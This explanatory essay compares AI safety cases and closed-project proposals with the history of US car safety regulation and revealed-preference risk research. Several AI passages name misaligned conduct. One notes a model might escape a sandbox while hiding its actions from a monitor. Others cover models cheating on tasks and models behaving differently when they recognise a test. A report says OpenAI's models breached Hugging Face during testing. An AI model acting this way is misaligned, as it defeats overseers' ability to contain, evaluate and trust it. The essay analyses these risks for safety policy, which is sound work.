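A threshold sets how safe a system has to be, and the developer then has to show that the system meets it. In several dangerous industries, developers do this with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless vehicles. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context, so a case for letting a company's own engineers use a model would not cover releasing it to teenagers.

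The simplest way for a developer to argue that its model won't help anyone carry out a major cyberattack is to show that the model isn't capable enough. The evidence would be that skilled testers tried hard to get such help and failed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests this approach for current systems and notes that existing company policies already imply it. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards are effective, or that the model won't use the ability to cause catastrophic harm. Both claims are harder to support because they require ruling out behaviour in situations that nobody has tried, while a model's capabilities can be tested fairly directly.

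Writing all this down is more useful than listing test results, because a reviewer can see which claim each test is meant to support and challenge the weakest one. If the testers spent two days on the model and a criminal gang could spend six months, the claim that the model can't help with an attack rests on an assumption about effort that a critic can point to. However, *Safety cases for frontier AI* described the methodology as still at an early stage and called for more research before anyone could establish best practices.

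In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the safety argument from release to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could soon make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

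According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers avoid rewarding models that cheat on a task, use versions of the model under training to look for holes in its own containment, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the reviewers would include the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and the managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

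These guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, and left out internal and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) filled some of the gap. It announced that the company had introduced safety cases, and described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to employee use, and again before public release. A safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board may oversee these decisions. This partly matches what Mizrahi asked for, since the company has to make a case before the public gets access. But everyone who hears the case belongs to OpenAI or to the foundation's board. Drug companies also have capable scientists who could veto a bad drug, but governments still don't let them approve their own products.

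OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails the others can limit the damage. By the same arithmetic as in aviation, if a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) fails once in 100 attacks and the monitoring misses one attack in 100, the two together should let through one in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. They may well not be, because a model skilled enough at hacking to escape the sandbox might also be unusually good at hiding its actions from the monitor. A safety case that multiplies the two figures needs evidence that the failures are independent.

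### One closed project

Some advocates of proving safety before release doubt that companies racing each other will ever hold themselves to that standard. They want a single project to develop the technology, so that nobody gains by releasing first.

In the *Financial Times* in April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth described a version of this approach that he called "the Island". Researchers would build the most powerful AI systems in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and building them anywhere else would be illegal. A system could leave the island for commercial use only when it was provably safe. Taken literally, that standard is stricter than any set by the NRC or the aviation authorities, whose goals allow for a small probability of disaster.

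Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international institution based on a similar idea. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a global moratorium on everyone else. The moratorium would exempt narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, so a hospital could presumably keep using software that reads X-rays. Members would share the benefits equitably.

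*Taking control* (2023) proposes MAGIC, a consortium that would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, with security clearances for staff. Innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and beneficial for humanity. A global cap on computing power would let the consortium's researchers study how to control powerful systems without having to keep up with competitors. This is probably the best argument for centralising the work. With no rivals, the consortium would lose only time if it stopped for six months to check a worrying result, while a company might lose its market.

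Not all later plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, have this purpose. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the comparison in February 2025 when she promised large shared computing facilities where scientists and companies could build advanced models. Her plan would centralise the equipment, but it sets no safety test that a model must pass before public release.

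None of the closed versions gives a number for the chance of failure that the leaders and experts should accept. "Provably safe" and "safe and beneficial for humanity" don't set one, so a single project would still need something like the NRC's goals, written for a technology with a much shorter record. Hausenloy and colleagues also don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or which laws would enforce it. If a large country stayed out, the race would continue and the project would face the same pressure to hurry that companies face now.

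### What tests before release can miss

Advocates of staged release rightly object to all these schemes that no test can anticipate what millions of people will do with a product. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 volunteers has about a one-in-four chance of producing any cases, while a release to ten million people would produce about a thousand. Volunteers in a controlled setting also use a product differently from a bored teenager or a fraudster.

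Unlike a medicine, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its safety harder to prove. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study of the gaps between how AI agents behave in safety evaluations and in real use, and of how those gaps relate to the models' interpretation of a test. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models notice they are being tested, and to set levels at which this blocks a run. A good result from a model that recognised the test is much weaker evidence of safety than it appears, however many times the developer repeats it.

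But the reply shows only that testing before release is insufficient. Mizrahi noted that drug companies keep running trials after approval to study a medicine's long-term effects and its effects in a larger population. A regulator can require evidence before release and continue monitoring afterwards. The two sides still disagree about how much a developer has to show before anyone in the public is exposed, and whom it has to convince.

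The reply is also much stronger for some harms than for others. It works well for faults that depend on the variety of users, such as bad advice in a situation no tester thought of, but it hardly applies to dangers the developer can name beforehand. Biologists can test directly whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, and it would be perverse to wait for a member of the public to find out. OpenAI's framework gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose damage is either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harmful incident after release is a terrible way to learn about such risks, and testers at least know what to look for beforehand.

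The reply also doesn't address harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so a stricter check at release would have come too late, as would any lesson from public use. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models act as their developers intend, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). New monitoring increased the computing needed for the activity it covered by an estimated 20%, and stricter security significantly delayed research.

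If training and testing can themselves harm outsiders, advocates of proving safety before release also have to ask for evidence before those stages. This applies at least as strongly to an island or a MAGIC, because either would run the world's most capable systems behind the same kind of isolation that failed at OpenAI.

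## How car safety standards grew out of deaths on the road

American carmakers did not have to prove that their cars were safe before selling them. The first federal safety standards took effect on 1 January 1968, after cars had killed tens of thousands of Americans a year for decades. Cars are therefore a good test of whether experience with a technology leads to safety standards, and how long that takes.

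### A century of death rates

Statisticians usually measure road deaths against the miles people drive. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a rate of 18 deaths per 100 million miles for 1925. In 1966, when Congress passed the law that led to the first standards, the rate was 5.5, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. In 2025 the rate was 1.10, and 36,640 people died, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that sets the standards.

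Most of this fall came before federal standards. The rate dropped by 12.5 deaths in the 41 years before the 1966 law and by 4.4 in the 59 years after it. That comparison favours the early years because the rate was higher then, but the percentage declines were similar, at about 2.9% a year before 1966 and 2.7% a year since. CDC had presented the long decline as a public health achievement. In *Death and injury from motor vehicle crashes*, Richter, Barach and colleagues replied that most of it preceded the safety effort and called the record a failure.

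The long-run averages don't show the short-term changes around the 1966 law, though. According to CDC, the death rate had risen for five years in a row before the law and was falling again by 1970. Without the standards, the long-run decline might have stalled, but the averages can't confirm that or rule it out.

How safe driving appears also depends on whether deaths are counted per mile or per person. The rate per mile helps someone decide whether to take a particular trip, but judging how many lives a society loses to its cars requires the rate per person. According to the broadcaster PBS, deaths per 100,000 people were almost exactly the same in 1997 as in 1921 because Americans had come to drive so much more.

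Between 1960 and 2012, the death rate per mile for people inside cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, an NHTSA report, tried to separate the causes. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles and greater use of seat belts alone would have cut the risk to 44% of its 1960 level, and that all other causes alone would have cut it to 43%. Multiplying the two gives the 19% that remained. The other causes include motorways and guardrails, laws against drunk driving, faster ambulances and better surgery. They also include changes not made for safety, such as a shrinking share of young drivers and migration from the countryside to cities.

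That looks like an even split, but the law scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, used an earlier edition of the same research to conclude that nearly three quarters of the reduction did not depend on the vehicle technologies. Both are correct. Kahane's figures show that the rate fell from 4.26 deaths per 100 million miles to 0.82 in 2012, and that it would have been 1.86 without the technologies. Other causes therefore account for 2.40 of the 3.44 drop in the rate, or about 70%, but the technologies removed more than half of the remaining risk.

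Kahane estimates that vehicle technologies prevented only 3.5% of potential occupant deaths in 1970, because most cars on the road were older than the standards. CDC nonetheless credits new features in cars and roads with "rapid" results by that year. The large gains between 1965 and 1975 came from the baby boomers growing out of their teens and the government finishing many of the interstate highways. The share of potential deaths prevented by vehicle technologies rose steeply only after 1984, and reached 56% in 2012.

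### From crash research to the 1966 Act

In the 1920s, city residents fought over whether cars belonged on the streets. For some decades afterward, officials mostly blamed crashes on bad drivers. That began to change in the 1950s, when researchers at Cornell University collected police and medical reports on thousands of crashes to learn which part of the car had injured each person, regardless of who caused the crash. They found what death counts alone could not have shown, that people were thrown out when doors burst open and that rigid steering columns crushed drivers' chests.

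Carmakers fitted stronger door locks, and in 1956 some began to offer lap belts as an optional extra. Few customers wanted the belts. Kahane estimates that all vehicle safety technologies saved 115 lives in 1960, a year when 28,183 people died inside cars and light trucks.

The lawyer Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) created pressure for safety standards by accusing carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. His best-known example was the Chevrolet Corvair, which he said tended to go out of control. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 without a dissenting vote.

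In *Safety at Any Price?*, the economist Walter Oi listed three reasons critics gave for calling the Corvair unreasonably risky: it harmed unsuspecting drivers and bystanders, insurance and liability law did not fully compensate the victims, and a better design would have avoided the harm. None of these reasons depends on how many people bought the car. In 1972, however, a government study found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. The most famous evidence behind the law was therefore weak, though the general complaint about car interiors was sound.

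According to Mashaw and Harfst, the Act required the new agency to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" with standards that were practicable and objective. It didn't specify how much risk was reasonable, but Congress made clear that safety took priority over cost. The agency's first director, William Haddon, was a public health physician who treated crashes rather like a disease. He looked at the person, the vehicle and the road, and asked what could be done about each before, during and after a crash. Padding the dashboard, for example, could reduce injuries even when drivers made mistakes.

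Congress told the agency to issue its first standards by the end of January 1967 and to base them on existing standards, so they mostly required what some carmakers were already doing. NHTSA later identified eighteen technologies in its standards that had saved lives in passenger cars. Manufacturers had introduced all of them voluntarily before the relevant standards, and fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when those standards took effect.

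This resembles what Wildavsky hoped for, with many companies trying different things and the rest copying what worked. Customers who bought the early versions were in effect the first stage, though nobody planned it that way. But twelve years passed between the first factory-fitted lap belts and the first federal standards, which required cars to have belts but didn't require anyone to wear them.

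### Belts, interlocks and airbags

Standard 208, which covers how a car protects its occupants in a crash, has probably saved more lives than all of NHTSA's other standards combined. Mashaw and Harfst report that, by NHTSA's own figures, it accounted for 73% of the lives the standards saved in 2002. It took about thirty years to reach roughly its modern form.

Few Americans wore seat belts, and even in 1981 only about 11% did, according to the CDC. NHTSA therefore proposed in 1969 to require protection that worked without any effort from the occupant, such as an airbag or a self-fastening belt. Chrysler challenged the resulting rule in court, and in 1972 the judges struck down most of it because they thought the test method was not objective enough. They left one alternative in place, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Ford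 had lobbied for the interlock and NHTSA had opposed it, but carmakers now fitted it to their 1974 models.

Drivers hated the interlock and sent Congress many complaints. Supporters estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but in 1974 Congress banned the requirement, along with any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

This was a negotiation about acceptable risk of the kind Achiam described. People used the technology, disliked it and got the rule changed within about a year. But the two sides were unevenly matched, because a driver whose car wouldn't start with a bag of groceries on the seat knew what to complain about, while the people the interlock would have saved couldn't know who they were.

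The complaints of 1974 did not reveal a lasting limit on what the public would accept. In 1984 states began to pass laws that fined people for not wearing a belt, which is arguably more intrusive than a car that won't start without one. Belt use reached 68% by 1997 and 86% by 2012. The number of lives that vehicle technologies saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, even though most of the belts had been in the cars for years. Kahane attributes this increase to the belt laws.

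The interlock also affected what officials were willing to do next. In 1976 William Coleman, the secretary of transportation, concluded that automatic protection was feasible and affordable, but he expected the public to resist it, so he proposed a staged release, beginning with a trial in up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered automatic protection in all new cars, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration revoked that order in 1981, on the grounds that carmakers now planned to comply by installing automatic belts that people could detach.

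Insurance companies, which pay for crashes, sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered a rule requiring only airbags. The agency already had the evidence and had to give reasons for ignoring it. NHTSA ordered automatic protection again in 1984, and in 1991 Congress specifically required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

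By the late 1990s many cars had airbags, and investigators had traced dozens of children's deaths to them, many in minor crashes that the child would otherwise have survived. NHTSA's crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, in a car that hit a wall at 30 miles an hour. To stop a body that size, the airbag had to inflate with great force. A child thrown forward by hard braking, or a baby in a rear-facing seat, might be right up against the bag when it went off.

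Carmakers had warned in the 1970s about the danger airbags posed to children, so it could be foreseen before the bags were in wide use. Once they were, the deaths could be counted, and bereaved parents demanded a change. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a different test, and carmakers redesigned their bags for the 1998 and 1999 models to inflate less forcefully. NHTSA later required more advanced bags that switch off or inflate gently when a child is in the seat. Kahane estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,930 lives in 2012, and notes that restraining children correctly in the back seat removes the danger to them.

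Even in the 1990s, airbags saved many more people than they killed. But most of the people they saved were adults, and some of the children they killed would have survived in an older car without airbags. A safety standard based only on net lives saved would have approved those early airbags.

### How NHTSA counts the lives saved

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts saved more than 330,000 of these, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

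Deaths prevented by a safety feature cannot be counted directly, so NHTSA estimates them from the deaths that still occur. It has kept a record of every fatal crash in the country since 1975, and it has published 82 evaluations of individual technologies. A typical evaluation compares vehicles made just before and just after a model received a feature to estimate the percentage by which the feature reduces deaths in a certain kind of crash.

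Kahane illustrates how the percentages combine with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology:

| Feature added | Reduction in deaths | Lives saved | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1,000 |
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 121 | 879 |
| Lap and shoulder belt, worn | 42% | 369 | 510 |
| Frontal airbag | 25.3% | 129 | 381 |

The model runs this in reverse. If the records show 381 belted drivers killed in modern cars with all three features, the model estimates that 1,000 would have died without them, so the features saved 619. Each percentage applies only to the deaths that remain after the earlier features. The airbag is therefore counted as saving 129 lives, though it would have saved 253 if it had come first. Changing the order changes each feature's share of the lives saved but not the total.

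The total includes lives saved by features that carmakers added voluntarily, so it isn't the number saved by regulation, though it is often read that way. It also assumes a baseline in which cars kept their 1960 technology for half a century and nobody ever wore a seat belt. Mashaw and Harfst found the same assumption in the 2004 edition hardly plausible. Some carmakers would surely have kept improving their cars without a law, though perhaps only their expensive cars.

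### Whether safer cars bring riskier driving

The estimate also assumes that people drive the same way whatever car they are in, which the economist Sam Peltzman disputed in 1975. He argued that drivers weigh the time saved by going faster against the danger, so they may drive faster if crashes become less deadly. He concluded that the federal standards had not reduced road deaths at all, because an increase in crashes had offset the protection.

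Suppose belts and padding cut a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 40%. If drivers respond by driving less carefully and have two thirds more crashes, as many of them die as before. Pedestrians don't have this protection, so their deaths rise by two thirds. On this account, a safety standard moves risk from car buyers to other people.

Oi accepted the argument in 1977 and used it against compulsory standards in general. But Peltzman's data ended in 1972, when most cars on the road still predated the standards or had only the first of them. Kahane estimated that the technologies prevented about 5% of occupant deaths that year. An effect that small would be hard to find in national totals when millions of teenagers were starting to drive, so Peltzman might have found no benefit even if drivers had not changed their behaviour.

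Later evidence suggests that drivers did not fully offset safety improvements by driving more dangerously. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states before and after they passed belt laws, and reported in 2003 that the laws reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign of more careless driving. They also found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA assumed. Kahane's figures show that between 1983 and 2012 the risk due to the vehicle halved, while the risk due to everything else fell slightly. The latter should have roughly doubled if drivers had cancelled out the gain from safer vehicles. The pedestrian death rate, which should have risen under Peltzman's theory, fell by 41% between 1975 and 1997, according to the CDC, though people may also have walked less.

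Drivers may still take more risks in safer cars, since better roads and fewer drunk drivers could mask a modest effect. A regulator who wants to know what a standard achieved therefore has to count harm to other people as well as to the product's users.

### From rules to recalls

NHTSA issued most of its important standards in its first eight years. Mashaw and Harfst blame the slowdown partly on the courts, which decided ten cases about the agency's rules between 1968 and 1978 and ruled against it in six. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, but NHTSA was trying to force carmakers to adopt technologies because hardly anyone used them yet. Carmakers could also sue before they had tried to comply, so compliance never produced that evidence.

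In effect, the judges wanted the results of a staged release that nobody was required to carry out. Coleman's 500,000 cars might have provided those results.

The same courts gave NHTSA wide latitude on recalls, in which a manufacturer has to repair a defective product it has already sold. NHTSA only had to show that a part important to safety had failed more than a trivial number of times. It did not have to prove what caused the failures or that anyone had been hurt. In 1974, in the same law that banned the interlock, Congress strengthened NHTSA's recall power and made manufacturers pay for the repairs. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980.

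Recalls are the most direct way of learning from use, since they begin with things going wrong on the road, but they address only a small part of the problem. In a congressionally funded survey of 5,471 crashes, the condition of the vehicle was the main reason for only 2.4%, and some of those were due to poor maintenance. Recalls fix defective parts, so they can't do much about a car that protects people badly even when every part works as designed. Mashaw and Harfst cite one statistical model in which a recall reduces crashes of the recalled car by about 10%, but they consider the overall benefit unproven.

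In 2013, another law professor, Cary Coglianese, disputed their history before a Senate subcommittee. He said that after its defeats in court, NHTSA kept issuing plenty of rules and recalls did not rise. He agreed that the annual average fell from 49 final rule documents in the first decade to 19 in the second. Mashaw and Harfst answered that the later rules did very little. According to NHTSA's research, Standard 208 and six others that date from the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5% of the lives its standards saved in 2002. Mashaw and Harfst's argument seems stronger on the substance, because a count of documents gives a rule about labels the same weight as a rule about airbags.

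Since about 2000, NHTSA has issued more substantial rules again, but mostly to require what carmakers were already installing or planned to install, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Kahane estimates stability control saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it. When the industry goes first, the regulator has excellent evidence and faces few lawsuits. Mashaw and Harfst think this deference to industry, as in the long delay over airbags, may well have led to deaths.

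### What the Pinto memo calculated

The Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970, had a fuel tank that could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In the popular account, repeated in bad.technology's *Ford Pinto's Fatal Fuel Tank Could Be Fixed for $11 Per Car*, Ford calculated that paying the families of the dead would be cheaper than fitting an $11 part, and chose to pay.

There was a memo, and it did contain such a sum. Two Ford employees wrote it in 1973, when NHTSA was considering stricter limits on fuel leaks in crashes. They estimated that a modification at $11 per vehicle, on 12.5 million vehicles, would cost about $137 million. They expected it to prevent 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, which they valued as follows:

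- 180 deaths at $200,000 each: $36 million
- 180 serious burns at $67,000 each: $12.1 million
- 2,100 vehicles at $700 each: $1.5 million

The benefits came to $49.5 million, just over a third of the cost, so on these figures the modification was not worth making.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected the popular account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's memo covered all cars and light trucks sold in the United States, not just the Pinto. It dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and it estimated costs to society, leaving out what Ford might have to pay in court. Its value of $200,000 for a life came from NHTSA, which had published a figure of $200,725 in 1972. In WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*, a motoring journalist who had repeated the myth took it back after a Ford manager sent him to Schwartz's article.

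With those corrections, the memo is a plain example of deciding how much risk is acceptable. It applies a rule that Oi took from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that the best level of risk minimizes the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The engineers could estimate the 180 deaths and the $11 cost per vehicle, so whether the risk was acceptable depended almost entirely on the $200,000 value assigned to each death.

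That number had a weak basis. Most of it was the victim's lost future output, and NHTSA allowed only $10,000 for pain and suffering. With the other figures unchanged, the modification would have been worth its cost if a life was worth about $690,000. Oi reported two studies that inferred the value of a life from the extra wages workers accepted for dangerous jobs, a form of revealed preference, and they supported opposite conclusions about the fuel system. One put the value at $160,000 to $260,000, which would have left Ford's conclusion unchanged. The other went as high as $1.5 million, which would have justified spending twice as much as the modification cost.

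The calculation also looks different to a buyer. The 180 deaths, spread over 12.5 million vehicles, come to about one for every 69,000. Many buyers, especially those with children in the back, might well have paid $11 to remove that risk of burning to death, but nobody offered them the choice.

In a 1978 civil case, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a passenger badly burned in a Ford Pinto, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars that year. By then, NHTSA had linked 27 deaths to fires in Pintos hit from behind. Indiana also prosecuted Ford criminally. The law professor Richard Epstein, writing about the prosecution in 1980, recorded the charge that Ford had rushed to market a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000. The jury acquitted Ford.

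Seat belts saved far more people than that every week once Americans wore them. People were angriest when a company seemed to have done something wicked, but most deaths happened in other cases, so a regulator who chose what to fix based on public outrage would have spent the 1970s working on fuel tanks.

### Why the lessons took so long

Carmakers sold cars to anyone who could afford one, without planned stages, and for decades nobody collected the information that a staged release is supposed to provide. The national record of fatal crashes began only in 1975. Government statisticians had to adjust earlier counts to fit the modern definition of a road death, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The makers of driverless cars, by contrast, count their miles and crashes from the first day.

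Deaths on the road led to safety standards only after researchers had found out what injured people, Nader and others had turned the findings into a scandal, and Congress had created an agency with power over the carmakers. When one of these was missing, the deaths continued without much effect on the rules. The evidence for seat belts was strong long before most states required people to wear them. The regulator was willing to require airbags in 1969, but for years judges and politicians did not back the rule.

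Other rich countries had similar cars and similar kinds of crashes to learn from. In 2013 the American death rate from crashes was still more than twice their average, according to The Nation's Health, and front-seat belt use was lower in the United States than in those countries.

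## Whether using a technology shows that people accept its risk

Americans kept buying cars through decades when driving was many times deadlier per mile than it is now. If buying a product means accepting its risk, those buyers had accepted the higher death rate, and Congress had little reason to intervene. Achiam made a similar inference about AI when he wrote that the public seemed to have roughly agreed that OpenAI's products were safe enough for many everyday tasks.

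It is reasonable to look at what people do, because their choices have consequences for them that stating an opinion does not. Someone who buys a motorcycle, for example, has paid for it and could be hurt if it skids. In 1969 an engineer tried to estimate from choices like this how much risk society would accept from a new technology.

### Starr's calculation

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published his method in *Science* as *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He supposed that society had already, by trial and error, roughly balanced the danger of each established technology against its usefulness. According to Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975), a review of his work, he assumed that national accident records were good enough to show this balance and that the balance would last long enough to be useful for prediction.

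He measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure, which let him compare activities as different as skiing and using electricity. For example, American roads in 1966 had 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles. If cars averaged 30 miles an hour with two people in each, those miles took about 6.7 million person-hours, so the risk was roughly 0.8 deaths per million person-hours.

Starr then estimated what each activity was worth in dollars a year to the average person involved. For activities that people choose, such as hunting, he used the amount they spent. For activities they can't easily avoid, such as using the electricity supply, he used the amount the activity added to their income. He plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic scales and looked for one line through the voluntary risks and another through the involuntary ones.

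The two lines were about three divisions apart, which suggested that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Along each line, acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, or R = kB³, where R is the risk, B is the benefit and k is a constant. If people accept one death per 100 million hours from a technology worth $200 a year to each of them, the rule implies that they would accept 2³ = 8 deaths from one worth $400 and 3³ = 27 from one worth $600 over the same number of hours.

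Starr also thought people used the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick. About one American in a hundred died each year, mostly from disease, or about 1.1 deaths per million hours of life. The risk of car travel had fallen to slightly below that level as more people travelled by car. Since nearly everyone now did, Starr wrote that this level of risk probably reflected a "true societal judgement" of how much risk the benefit justified.

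Even if taken at face value, these results don't support a company that cites its sales as evidence that the public accepts its product's risk. If Starr was right about voluntary risk, people who never chose the product would tolerate only about a thousandth of the risk that its customers accept.

### What happened when others repeated it

Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen, working on an International Atomic Energy Agency research project, applied Starr's method to Starr's data and got different results.

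Part of the evidence for the cube rule came from miners, whose accident rates seemed to rise with about the cube of their wages. But most of a miner's wage is for the work itself and would be due even if the mine were perfectly safe. If one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another, twice as dangerous, pays $3.00, pay is only a fifth higher for double the risk, so the risk that miners accept appears to rise with nearly the fourth power of pay. If $2.00 of each wage is for the work itself, the extra pay for danger is 50 cents at the first mine and $1 at the second, so it doubles when the risk doubles. When Otway and Cohen made this subtraction with the real wages, the relationship between miners' risk and pay became essentially a straight line.

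They also noticed that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones had more accidents. Researchers who added other kinds of mining and other states to the analysis in 1971 concluded that the data didn't support any general relationship between pay and risk.

The rest of the evidence came from Starr's plots of everyday activities. On the best-fitting curve for voluntary risks, acceptable risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. For involuntary risks there were only four points: cars, airliners, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left it out, acceptable risk on the curve through the other three rose with the sixth power of the benefit. They didn't present this as a finding, since moving one of the three points would change the power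 drastically. The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so no fixed ratio separated them, and Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative.

The points could easily move, because they depended on how benefits were valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that it was just as reasonable to start from the output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries, which gave about $100. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk of a power station by a factor of 1,000, as much as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks. Under the sixth-power curve the factor is a million, so a regulator couldn't use either rule.

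A simpler problem with the disease yardstick is that people may have driven more because they could afford a car, whatever they thought of the danger. Disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation over the period in which car travel per person grew about sevenfold.

Otway and Cohen were fairly gentle with Starr, who had attached careful warnings to his results, and blamed later writers for treating his formulas almost as laws of behaviour. They agreed that people care whether they can control or avoid a risk, but doubted that accident statistics could ever measure how much, because people choose according to the danger they perceive rather than the actual danger, and often for reasons such as prestige that have little to do with safety.

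### Asking people instead

Another way to learn what people accept is to ask them. In *How Safe is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including cars, nuclear power, smoking, vaccinations and power mowers. Some participants rated how risky each one was, and others rated how beneficial it was. They gave 10 to the lowest item and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky got 20.

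Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor. The researchers defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. Participants also rated each risk on nine seven-point scales, such as how voluntary, how new and how dreaded it was.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated an earlier study online with 75 Americans, using the same 30 items and nearly the same instructions. Participants said that the current risk was about right in only 40% of their judgements. In half, they said that the activity should be safer, and in 10% that it could be riskier. If society had already settled on acceptable levels of risk by trial and error, most judgements should have been that the current risk was about right.

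The new participants were more content. They found the current risk acceptable in 66% of their judgements and too high in 26%. Many of the activities had become safer or more familiar since the 1970s, and the Oregon volunteers were a liberal, environmentally minded group, so it's hard to tell how far attitudes had changed. Some of the individual ratings are striking:

| Activity | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Times safer it would have to be |
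|---|---|---|---|
| Police work | 61 | 54 | 12.4–14.7 |
| Skiing | 21 | 29 | 7.1–12.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 4.7–7.9 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Commercial aviation | 51 | 34 | 0.7–0.8 |

The ranges cover the average answers of the participants who had rated risks and of those who had rated benefits. A figure below 1 means participants thought the activity could be somewhat riskier.

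Hardly any American can avoid cars, yet on average these participants wanted them to be five to eight times safer. That would mean cutting the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles to between about 0.14 and 0.22.

The ratings also fit the cube rule badly. Participants gave smoking the lowest benefit of all 30 items and cars one of the higher ones. If the rule applied to these ratings as it did to Starr's dollar figures, the acceptable risk from cars would be about 100 times that from smoking. Instead, participants would accept between four and nine times as much risk from smoking as from cars. Across all 30 items, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between an activity's perceived benefit and the risk people would accept from it, whereas the 1978 study had found a weak one.

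The participants also disagreed with Starr about what was voluntary. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), they rated airliners 2.9, cars 3.0 and electric power 4.2. Starr had based his involuntary curve on these three technologies, but the participants put airliners and cars on the voluntary side of the midpoint.

The survey answers are still not a good safety standard. The instructions called the task "difficult, if not impossible", and the results support that description. For example, it's odd to want skiing made seven to twelve times safer but handguns left as they were, since nobody has to ski. The survey also didn't tell participants what they would have to give up for greater safety. Someone who wants cars to be eight times safer might change their mind if that required a 20-mile-an-hour speed limit, and someone who strongly disliked the danger might already have been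 driving less.

People also ask for different levels of safety depending on who is in control. Research summarised in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) suggests that the public wants automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers before accepting them, partly because a death caused by a machine provokes more outrage than one caused by a person. Pedestrians and cyclists, whom human drivers endanger most, viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did. A company that studied only its own customers would miss the people with the most to gain or lose from automated cars.

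### What bootstrapping takes for granted

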